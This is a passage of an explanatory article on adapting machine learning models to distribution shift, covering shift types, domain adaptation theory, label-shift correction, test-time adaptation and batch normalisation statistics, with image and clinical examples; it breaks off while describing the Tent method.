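# Adapting machine learning models to data that differ from their training data

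## Why a model meets different data after release

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Its developers gather data, adjust the model until it does well on them, and then test it on further data from the same collection. The test result predicts later performance only if the inputs after release resemble the collected data. Often they do not, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or an epidemic changes which patients come in.

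The training data come from the *source distribution*, which determines how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. The *target distribution* is the corresponding distribution for the data the model receives in use. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*, and adaptation means adjusting the model to it.

The standard example comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of copies of ImageNet's test photographs altered with 15 kinds of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion at five levels of severity. The objects and their labels stay the same. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a neural network researchers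 have long used as a reference classifier, is 76.1% accurate on ImageNet and 18% accurate on ImageNet-C.

The 18% is an average for the highest severity. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports error rates at that level from 41.1% for changed brightness to 98.2% for impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture. The same network gets 39.8% right at the middle severity. This may be the fairer figure, because some of the worst images have lost the information that anyone would need to classify them. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object.

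A classifier that is more accurate on clean images does not necessarily lose less accuracy on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured each network's loss of accuracy under corruption on a scale where AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean photographs, yet it scores 105.0. ResNeXt-101, a much larger relative of ResNet-50, scores 80.1, so size and design help, but a good result on the source distribution is weak evidence about the size of the drop.

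### How a classifier answers and learns

A classifier computes one score per class and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a photograph, these might be 0.7 for frog, 0.2 for toad and 0.1 for lizard, so the classifier answers "frog". The classifier is *calibrated* if answers given with probability 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and one that is calibrated on source data may not be on target data.

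The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which in a modern network are millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Training changes them with the help of a *loss*, a number that is large when the model does badly. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. If the animal is a frog, the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36; if it is a toad, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. The *gradient* of the loss records how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly. A *gradient step* then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

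θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. This step is repeated over many examples. When training ends, developers normally fix the parameters and release the result, which is called a *frozen model*.

This loss needs the correct class, which usually nobody supplies after release, so adapting without labels requires a substitute loss. In their survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) write the basic update as a gradient step like the one above, but with a loss that takes only the new inputs and the model's own outputs.

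One such substitute is the *pseudo-label*, the class with the highest predicted probability, which the update uses in place of the true label. For the photograph above, the pseudo-label is "frog", and a gradient step raises its probability above 0.7 even if the animal is a toad. Training a model on its own pseudo-labels (*self-training*) can therefore reinforce wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Many of the methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) keep only the pseudo-labels that look reliable.

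### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y given X) = P(Y) P(X given Y)

P(X) is the frequency of each input, and P(Y given X) is the probability of each label given that input. The kind of repair that can work depends on which of the two has changed.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y given X) stays the same. ImageNet-C is one example. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical example, a model first trained nearly a decade ago to outline the layers of the retina on eye scans. Its training scans all came from one type of device, and its outlines were worse on scans from other types, which show the same anatomy differently. To repair the model,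 the researchers used the original version to produce pseudo-labels for scans from another type of device, then trained a second version on them, with strong artificial distortions added to the images. The new outlines are accurate on the example scan that the researchers publish.

*Label shift* is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the classes, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses dengue as an example. A classifier estimates whether a patient has dengue from data such as temperature, vomiting and white blood cell count. During an outbreak, the share of patients with dengue rises, but the symptoms of the disease stay the same.

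Label shift matters even for a model that has learned the symptoms perfectly. Suppose a certain set of symptoms is four times as common among dengue patients as among others. If 5% of all patients have dengue, a patient with these symptoms has it with a probability of about 17%. If an outbreak raises the share to 30%, the probability is about 63%. P(Y given X) therefore changes under label shift too, but the change follows entirely from the new class frequencies, so a correction needs only those frequencies. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) describes how, without a correction, the probabilities from medical image classifiers become miscalibrated and their decision threshold is no longer the best one. It proposes a workflow that adjusts a trained classifier using an estimate of the new prevalence, with no newly labelled images.

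*Concept shift* is a change in the correct label for a given input that a change in class frequencies cannot explain. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* raises this possibility for a model that predicts deterioration in heart patients from the records of a Boston hospital. If doctors at a second hospital intervene earlier, fewer patients there will deteriorate from the same physiological state, and the model's risk estimates will be too high. The readings might look the same at both hospitals, and then no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

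As a rule of thumb for deciding which description fits, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats label shift as a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Most research on adaptation during use assumes covariate shift, according to Xiao and Snoek. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well adaptation would work in a hospital whose treatment policy has changed.

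### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

The speed of a shift matters as much as its kind because it determines how much time and data are available for adapting a model. The University of Michigan had very little time in spring 2020, when its hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission, nurses reported too many alerts and the university paused them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names the changed mix of patients as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are short.

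A *gradual shift* is one in which every type of example changes only a little from one period to the next. Its effects can pass unnoticed for years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests another sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its own period. Because the comparison covers only two periods, it does not show whether performance declined steadily or dropped with a few changes in practice.

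Change can also *recur*. Dengue cases rise and fall with the seasons, so the class frequencies in one rainy season roughly predict those in the next. A model that adapts fully to each season and discards what it learned before has to relearn the same adjustment every year.

Real records rarely fit under just one of these headings. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that estimates, for more than five million US veterans, the probability of a hospital stay or death within 90 days. To separate slow change from sudden shocks, they compared the scores of 2016 to 2018 with those of 2019 and 2020, and found no significant deterioration in the earlier period. Over the whole span, precision (the share of flagged veterans who did go into hospital or die) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The fall began slightly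 earlier than the pandemic would explain. Calculated from the yearly counts, precision was already down from 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes the researchers measured in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect American hospitals.

The kind of shift is not obvious either. The algorithm flags the top tenth of scores every year, and in both 2016 and 2020 it caught about 48% of the veterans who later had the outcome. Its precision fell almost entirely because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. This would be label shift if fewer veterans were seriously ill, but concept shift if veterans were just as ill and stayed away from hospital. The published rates are not enough to tell which happened. Nineteen of the input variables also changed.

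### When the gap can be narrowed

Developers and users have four occasions to act, and these differ mainly in which data and labels are available.

| Stage | What it requires | What changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release: broader data, augmentation | Labelled source data, preferably varied; no target data | The training set | Developers must guess which shifts will come |
| Target data in hand: domain adaptation | A stock of unlabelled target inputs, plus labelled source data or a model trained on them | The model, before it answers on target data | Target data must exist before use |
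| During use: test-time adaptation | The trained model and unlabelled inputs as they arrive | The model or its internal statistics, alongside its predictions | No labels to check the updates; extra computing time |
| Periodically: retraining | Newly labelled target data | The model, in a new version | Cost and delay of labelling and validation |

*Augmentation* means training on altered copies of the data. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs together with versions repainted in other visual styles reduced its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale that counts all mistakes on corrupted images and again sets AlexNet at 100. The gain is partial, and narrower training transfers poorly. In earlier work that they cite, networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to others. Sreeram and colleagues argue that augmentation cannot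 feasibly cover the combinations of conditions that occur in the world. They treat test-time adaptation as a supplement that handles shifts augmentation does not cover.

Domain adaptation uses a sample of the target data instead of guessing what those data will look like. A common variant trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. Another, source-free adaptation, starts from the trained model and needs no source data, which helps where privacy rules keep patient records inside the hospital that collected them. Having target data does not always help. In the sepsis study, a model trained with a domain-adaptation method on the 2008–2016 records and 1,500 unlabelled samples from 2017–2019 missed about as many cases as a model trained in the ordinary way on the 2008–2016 records alone.

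In *test-time adaptation*, the model adapts during use, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. In the online form, it must make a prediction for each input or small batch before the next one arrives. Some methods need preparation during the original training. Others, called *fully test-time adaptation*, work with any suitable trained model as it is, which explains much of their appeal. However, the updates take computing time and may delay predictions.

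Retraining with labels is the only one of the four that can correct a concept shift directly, but it is slow. Ong and colleagues say it involves diagnosing the drift, collecting and labelling representative data, and validating the new version, which may have lost abilities that the old one had. Labels can be worth this effort, as they were for a second model of theirs, which measured the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The model had been trained only on healthy eyes, and in one eye with macular degeneration it labelled a detachment of tissue as choroid. Training a new version on the model's own pseudo-labels would have repeated the mistake. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on newly annotated scans of diseased eyes, and the errors in that example nearly disappeared.

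This raises the questions of how a model can adapt to the data it meets when labels arrive late or never, and when adapting does more harm than leaving the model frozen. Adapting to those data also differs from searching for the cases that would break the model, which is the aim of worst-case training and stress testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich make this distinction in their definitions. Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy over distortions, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the most damaging small change that anyone could choose for each input. Such a change may never appear in the ordinary data from which an adapting model learns.

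## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about a shift

The operators of a deployed model can compare new inputs with the training data and count how often the model predicts each class, but they cannot count its mistakes without labels. The same unlabelled inputs may also fit several explanations that require different corrections, so every method of adapting without labels depends on some assumption about the shift.

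### A bound on the target error

A result on which much later theory builds comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider classifiers with two possible answers. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce. For every classifier h in H,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here error_T(h) is the target error, the share of target inputs that h gets wrong, and error_S(h) is the source error, which developers can measure on labelled source data.

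The middle term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to classifiers in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. If two classifiers agree on every source input and disagree on 30% of target inputs, the term is at least 0.3. Source labels cannot be used to choose between these two classifiers, but at least one must be wrong on many target inputs.

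Estimating this term requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it mistakes 45% of each kind for the other, the estimate is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. If it separates them perfectly, the estimate is 1 and the bound allows any target error. The estimate depends on how flexible the classifiers are. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, show two intermingled samples that a linear classifier cannot tell apart but a nonlinear one can, so the same data have a small divergence for one set H and a large one for another. Using a finite sample also adds a margin of error to the bound. This margin shrinks with more inputs and grows with the flexibility of H.

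The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the member of H for which that sum is smallest. It is small if a single classifier in H can do well on both distributions.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h\*. If h is wrong on a target input, either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which they disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their disagreement rate on source inputs. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

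Suppose the source error is 5% and ½ d(S, T) is 10%. If λ is 2%, the target error is at most 17%. If λ is 90%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The unlabelled inputs could be identical in both cases, because λ depends on the correct labels of target inputs. Pseudo-labels cannot replace these labels, because using them would only compare the model with itself. Redko and colleagues list the bounds that later researchers proved with other measures of divergence, and most of these also contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

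### Feature alignment and its failures

If λ is out of reach, an obvious plan is to reduce the other two terms. A neural network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, its *features*, and computes the class scores from those. *Feature alignment* trains the network so that source and target features have the same distribution:

minimise: source error + α × distance between source features and target features

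The number α sets the weight given to the distance. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) describes a popular version, the domain-adversarial network. One part of the network computes features, another predicts the label from them, and a third predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features so that the label predictor succeeds and the domain predictor fails. These networks have done well on image benchmarks, including some where the source and target images hardly overlap.

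However, the bound does not justify the method, because λ is now defined for classifiers that see only the features, and it can rise while training reduces the other two terms. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are labelled 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are labelled 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. On these inputs, the rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right, so λ is 0.

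If the network adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one, the source and target features both fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so they align perfectly. But their labels are now opposite, with the upper half of that interval labelled 1 in the source and 0 in the target. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source therefore gets every target input wrong, and λ rises from 0 to 1. This can happen under covariate shift because the label of each original input stays the same.

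Unlabelled target data may not reveal that a model will fail on the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are points in a square and those in the upper half have label 1. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. In the source, the upper points are also the left points, so either coordinate is enough to predict the label. Each coordinate taken alone also has the same uniform distribution in the source and the target. A network that keeps only the vertical position and one that keeps only the horizontal position can therefore both reach zero source error and perfect alignment between source and target representations, but the first classifies every target point correctly while the second misclassifies them all.

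*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a variant in which unlabelled data do help. All target points lie on the vertical line through the middle of the square, so the left-right position has a different distribution in the two domains and alignment selects the height. This choice is correct, but only because the label depends on a feature with a similar distribution in both domains, and that remains an assumption.

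A change in class frequencies makes alignment fail in a more predictable way. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict each class as often in the target as in the source. Wu and colleagues use a source with 50% dogs and 50% cats and a target with 25% dogs and 75% cats. A classifier that is perfect on the source will then call half of the target animals dogs, so at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. In general, such a classifier's target error is at least the change in the frequency of dogs, so a change from 90% to 10% would mean an error of at least 80%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) contains an example in which alignment does worse than random guessing, although a classifier trained on the source alone would have worked on the target.

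Zhao and colleagues prove a related result that also covers classifiers with some source error:

error_S + error_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains, and D_Z is the distance between their feature distributions, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. It gives only a weak lower bound on error. For the cats and dogs, perfect alignment gives a combined error of at least about 2.4%.

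Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network on four transfers between collections of handwritten and photographed digits, whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They found the same pattern on data they had deliberately unbalanced. Someone without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

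Wu and colleagues propose a looser form of alignment that lets target features be denser than source features by up to a chosen factor. In the cats and dogs example, a factor of 1.5 allows a perfect classifier. The looser alignment improved their results when class frequencies had changed, but an alignment that swaps the classes can also satisfy it. They describe guaranteeing the right alignment as an open question.

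Alignment can still improve results. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) reports that its version outperformed ordinary source training and four other alignment methods. The paper's bound on the target loss has separate terms for a mismatch in the features and a mismatch in the labels that go with given features. Nguyen and colleagues note that with unlabelled target data, often only the feature mismatch can be reduced. Benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that alignment will help a particular hospital, unless it has reason to think that aligning the features will also align the labels that go with them.

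### Weighting the source data under covariate shift

Under covariate shift there is an older method that leaves the features alone. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the frequency of input x in the source and the target, and ℓ(x) for the model's expected loss on x. Since the labels that go with x are unchanged, ℓ(x) is the same in both distributions, and

target loss = Σ p_T(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × ℓ(x)

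The right-hand side is an average over source data with each example weighted by p_T(x)/p_S(x), a method called *importance weighting*. The weights depend only on inputs, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate them, and the labels come from the source.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's labelled scans come from scanner A, on which a model errs 2% of the time, and 10% come from scanner B, on which it errs 12% of the time. Its source error is 3%. If the hospital later uses both scanners equally, each scan from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each scan from B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The hospital should now expect the weighted error, which is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 12%, or about 7%. If the developers retrain the model with these weights, each mistake on a scan from B counts five times.

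The method fails if the labelled data contain no scans from B, because p_S(x) is then zero and the weight is undefined. It is also unreliable when such scans are rare. If one labelled scan in a thousand came from B, each B scan would have a weight of 500, and half of the estimate would depend on a handful of images. Johansson and colleagues state the condition as a minimum frequency that the source must have wherever the target has data. With enough labelled examples, the weighted estimate then converges on the true target loss, but its variance is large when that minimum is small. They add that images and other high-dimensional inputs typically fail the condition. Wu and colleagues give the example of moving from greyscale to colour pictures, where the weights are unbounded.

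This also explains why distance between distributions is a poor guide to whether adaptation can work. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems using a common measure of distance. In the first, the source covers the whole target, so importance weighting is possible. In the second, part of the target has no source data, yet the measured distance is smaller. They propose measuring the lack of coverage instead, which is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

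### Estimating new class frequencies

Correcting for label shift takes only the new class frequencies, and the model's own predictions can supply an estimate of them. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who are ill and 20% of people who are healthy. If label shift holds, these two rates remain the same after release. Let π be the share of people who are ill in the new population. The share that the test flags is then

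0.9 π + 0.2 (1 − π)

If the model flags 34% of the clinic's patients, then 0.2 + 0.7 π = 0.34, so π = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20. This calculation requires no new diagnoses. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, and the rates at which the model confuses each class with each other class come from the source data.

The clinic can use this estimate to correct individual predictions, as in the dengue example. If half of the people in the training data were ill, the odds of illness have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so the clinic divides each patient's predicted odds by four. A predicted probability of 0.7 (odds of 7:3) becomes about 0.37 (odds of 7:12).

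The estimate of π is less reliable when the test separates the groups poorly. Here an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 points. If the test flagged 50% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, the same error would move it by ten points. If the test flagged both groups equally often, the flagged share could not be used to estimate π.

A flagged share of 34% does not prove label shift. The clinic would also see 34% flagged if only 10% of the patients were ill and a new laboratory machine had raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 28%. A share below 20% or above 90% would rule label shift out, because no prevalence could produce it, but any share in between is compatible with label shift.

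### Two deployments that look the same

Each correction described so far works for one kind of shift, so a practitioner has to choose one or leave the model frozen. In *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) ask whether the available evidence can determine that choice. Their answer applies to any procedure that makes the choice from unlabelled data before adapting the model.

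In one constructed example, two deployments have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in the correct labels. Three kinds of input make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the data in both. Adapting the frozen classifier lowers its error rate from 56.25% to 25% in one deployment and raises it from 21% to 52.75% in the other.

Let p be the probability that a selector chooses to adapt. The evidence is the same in both deployments, so p is too. The selector is right with probability p where adapting is better and 1 − p where freezing is better. If the two deployments are equally likely, it is right half the time on average, whatever p is. Each wrong choice in the example loses at least 31.25 percentage points of accuracy, so the average loss is at least 15.6 points, and more unlabelled data would not reduce it.

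The argument depends on both deployments being equally likely. If a hospital knows from experience that adapting helps in nine out of ten of its data shifts, it can always adapt and be wrong one time in ten. Other assumptions can rule out one of the deployments, as gradual self-training does by assuming that the data change in small steps. Accuracy estimates made without labels also depend on such assumptions.

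Evidence is often similar but not identical. Jhawar and Wang measure the difference by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions of evidence and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With equal prior probabilities, the chance of a wrong choice is at least (1 − total variation)/2, so at a total variation of 0.6, any selector chooses wrongly at least 20% of the time. They describe the underlying statistical argument as classical and their contribution as applying it to test-time adaptation.

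An operator can identify the best action from the evidence exactly when the same action is best in every deployment that could have produced that evidence. The operator does not need to know the target labels, or even the error of each option.

### A worked example: moved data or changed frequencies

Jhawar and Wang illustrate the problem with an example simple enough to calculate by hand. Each input is a single number. In the source distribution, half the inputs belong to a positive class with mean μ and half to a negative class with mean −μ, and both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The frozen model classifies inputs above 0 as positive. The adapting model *recentres* by moving this threshold to the average of the unlabelled inputs it has received.

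With μ = 2 and σ = 1, each class centre is two standard deviations from the threshold, so the source error is about 2.3%. After release, the average input is 1 instead of 0.

One explanation is that all the data moved up by 1, as might happen if a sensor began to read too high. The classes are now centred on −1 and 3. At the old threshold, the model misclassifies 15.9% of negatives and 0.1% of positives, an average of 8.0%. The error on negatives is high because their centre is only one standard deviation from the threshold. Recentring moves the threshold to 1, halfway between the classes, and brings the average error back to 2.3%.

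The other explanation is that the classes stayed in place and positives became more common. With 75% positives, the average is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, the same as before. The frozen model still misclassifies 2.3% of each class. Recentring to 1 puts the threshold only one standard deviation below the positives' mean and raises the error to 0.75 × 15.9% + 0.25 × 0.1%, or 11.9%. The threshold should instead move down, to about −0.27, because positives are more common.

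The label-shift correction described above has the opposite weakness. If the frequencies changed, it correctly estimates the 75% share and sets the best threshold, which gives an error of 1.9%. If the data moved, the frozen model labels about 58% of inputs positive, and the correction wrongly treats this as a rise in positives. It then lowers the threshold to −0.08, when the threshold should have been raised to 1.

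| Action | Error if the data moved by 1 | Error if positives rose to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the threshold at 0 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Recentre on the average | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Correct for label shift | 9.0% | 1.9% |

An operator who knows only the average cannot choose between the columns. With all the inputs, the operator can also compute the variance, which is 5 if the data moved and 4 if the frequencies changed, so a large enough sample would separate the two explanations. The test is conclusive only if no third explanation is possible, such as a change in the spread of each class.

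These figures assume a sample so large that its average is exact. A small batch may contain more positives than usual by chance, and recentring then moves the threshold for no reason. Jhawar and Wang prove that, when the data really did move by some distance δ, there is a single critical distance below which the frozen model is better and above which recentring is better. For a batch of n inputs it is approximately

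δ_c ≈ √(μ² + σ²) / √n

For small shifts, the frozen model's extra error is proportional to δ². Recentring removes the shift but leaves an error in the estimated average. The mean square of that error is the variance of the inputs divided by n, or (μ² + σ²)/n, and the extra error it causes is proportional to this mean square, with the same constant. The two extra errors are therefore equal when δ² = (μ² + σ²)/n, and taking the square root gives the formula.

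With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical distance is about 0.5 for 20 inputs and 0.22 for 100. For a shift of 1, recentring on about five inputs gives roughly the same error as leaving the model frozen. The exact errors are 7.9% with recentring on five inputs and 8.0% for the frozen model. Recentring on 100 inputs reduces the error to 2.5%.

### When the order of the data matters

Neural networks are far more complicated than one threshold, so Jhawar and Wang also tested whether similar reversals occur on public benchmarks. They compared a frozen model with four test-time adaptation methods on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with corruptions like those of ImageNet-C. The frozen model was best in 339 of 675 simulated deployments.

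One experiment presented the same images twice, once in random order and once in an order that made successive images correlated. The best of the five options changed in 157 of 270 such pairs. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, it changed in 33 of 36. The frozen model's predictions do not depend on the order, but a method that updates itself as images arrive can end up with different parameters. A summary that ignores the order is the same for both presentations, so a selector that relies only on such a summary cannot respond to the difference.

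They then trained selectors to predict the best option and measured how much more error each choice produced than the best one. On CIFAR-100-C, always keeping the frozen model added 4.98 percentage points of error on average. The best selector that ignored the order added 1.17 points, and one that tracked how the frozen model's outputs varied over time added 0.31. On DomainNet-126, a selector using eleven numbers that described this variation picked the best option in 93.3% of 90 deployments, while one using a much larger summary without the order did no better than never adapting.

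The DomainNet-126 result is less impressive than it looks, because detecting the order was nearly enough to choose the right method. The frozen model did best in all 36 deployments with correlated images, and a single adaptation method did best in most of the others. The advantage on CIFAR-100-C also depended on how Jhawar and Wang built the deployments. When they generated the streams at random, the best selector that ignored the order lost 0.21 points, and the one that tracked it lost 0.34. All of these experiments used one main family of source models.

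## Updating a model from unlabelled test batches: normalisation statistics and entropy

Many image networks contain a step much like the recentring in the worked example above. It subtracts an average from the network's internal numbers and divides by their spread. Normally the average and spread come from the training data. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces them with values from the new data. Some methods also train a few parameters on the model's own predictions, while others leave the network unchanged and correct its answers.

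### How batch normalisation works

An image network computes its features in layers, and each layer has many *channels*. A channel records how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each position in the picture. These numbers are its *activations*. *Batch normalisation* rescales each channel separately:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

output = γ x̂ + β

Here x is an activation, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over all images in a batch and all positions in each image, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training.

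During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. After release, the model normally uses running averages of them saved from the training data, so that its prediction for one picture does not depend on the other pictures in the batch. These stored normalisation statistics describe the source distribution and can be wrong for the target.

Suppose a channel's activation is 6 where there is an edge and 2 where there is none, and both are equally common. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are 1 and −1, which γ = 1 and β = 0 leave unchanged. Most of these networks then replace negative numbers with 0, so later layers receive 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise.

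Suppose fog halves the activations to 3 and 1. With the stored statistics, the normalised values are −0.5 and −1.5. Both then become 0, so later layers receive no information about the edge. But the foggy batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalising with these values gives 1 and −1 again. Re-estimating the statistics cancels any change that multiplies a whole channel by a positive number or adds a constant to it.

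Re-estimating the normalisation statistics helps less against noise. Suppose noise adds a random amount to each activation, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. The channel's mean rises from 4 to 7 and its standard deviation from 2 to 2.5. With the stored statistics, positions without an edge would average 0.5 instead of −1, so many of them would look like weak edges. With new statistics, edges average 0.8 and other positions −0.8, close to the original values of 1 and −1. But each value still varies randomly by about 0.6, and rescaling the channel cannot remove this variation.

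Two groups tested this correction on corrupted photographs at about the same time. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that it raised ResNet-50's average accuracy across all severities of ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recorded the network's activations. On corrupted images, many activations fell outside the range seen in training, and the new statistics brought most of them back into it. Correcting only the last normalisation layer made the predictions worse than no correction, which suggests that the errors build up through the earlier layers.

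### Why the batch must be large and varied

As with recentring, an average over a small batch is unreliable. Schneider and colleagues found that ResNet-50 needed batches of about eight images before the new statistics worked better than the stored ones, and that the gain levelled off after 16 to 32 images. On small photographs with ten classes, Nado and colleagues found little improvement beyond 100 images per batch.

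With fewer pictures, an operator can blend the two sets of statistics:

μ_blend = N/(N + n) × μ_source + n/(N + n) × μ_test

The variance follows the same rule. n is the number of test pictures, and N is the number of pictures the source statistics count as. With N = 16 and n = 8, the blend is two-thirds source and one-third test. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 pictures. With N = 16, even a single test picture lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. A single picture can help because it supplies an activation for every position in a channel, although these activations are not independent.

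A large batch can still give misleading statistics if its pictures are too similar. If every position in a batch contained an edge, all activations in the toy channel would be 6, and so would their mean. Every normalised value would then be 0, and the network would lose the evidence that edges were present. A camera that follows one animal for a minute produces a milder version of this problem. The correction treats a change in what the pictures show as a change in how they look, as recentring did when positives became more common.

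The pictures in a batch should also have the same shift. If half are foggy and half are noisy, the average statistics suit neither half. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruption types and severities, the correction reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues found an improvement with up to 19 types of corruption mixed, but their main measure in that test was calibration, which can improve while accuracy stays the same.

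If the stored statistics already suit the test data, re-estimating them only adds error. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Re-estimation also did worse than the stored statistics on corrupted images when the network had been pre-trained on 300 million pictures, possibly because those pictures already included similar damage.

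An operator can sometimes reuse the statistics from one batch for later batches. Nado and colleagues did this with the first batch of each corruption, with little loss in performance. Reuse also stops a prediction from depending on the other pictures in its batch, but the operator must notice when the shift changes.

### Why this does not carry over to layer normalisation

Vision transformers, a widely used family of image networks, use *layer normalisation* instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance within each image, both in training and in use, so there are no stored source statistics to replace.

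The shift can still affect such a network. If fog halves the activations of an edge channel but leaves a colour channel unchanged, their relative sizes change, and normalising with a mean and variance computed across both channels cannot restore them.

Schneider and colleagues tested a related design, group normalisation, which computes statistics for groups of channels within one image. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4. The batch normalisation version had an error of 76.7 when its statistics were frozen and 62.2 when they were recomputed. They suggest that distribution shift is still present in networks without batch normalisation, but that the ordinary parameters absorb it, which makes it harder to correct. However, layer normalisation has scale and shift parameters, so methods that train these by gradient steps can still be used.

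### Tent: lowering the entropy of predictions

The best-known method of this kind is Tent, short for "test entropy", which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It starts by discarding the stored normalisation statistics and freezing every parameter except the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of the total. It then repeats five steps:

1. Take the next batch, for example 64 images, and normalise each layer with the batch's own mean and variance.
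2. Output the predictions.
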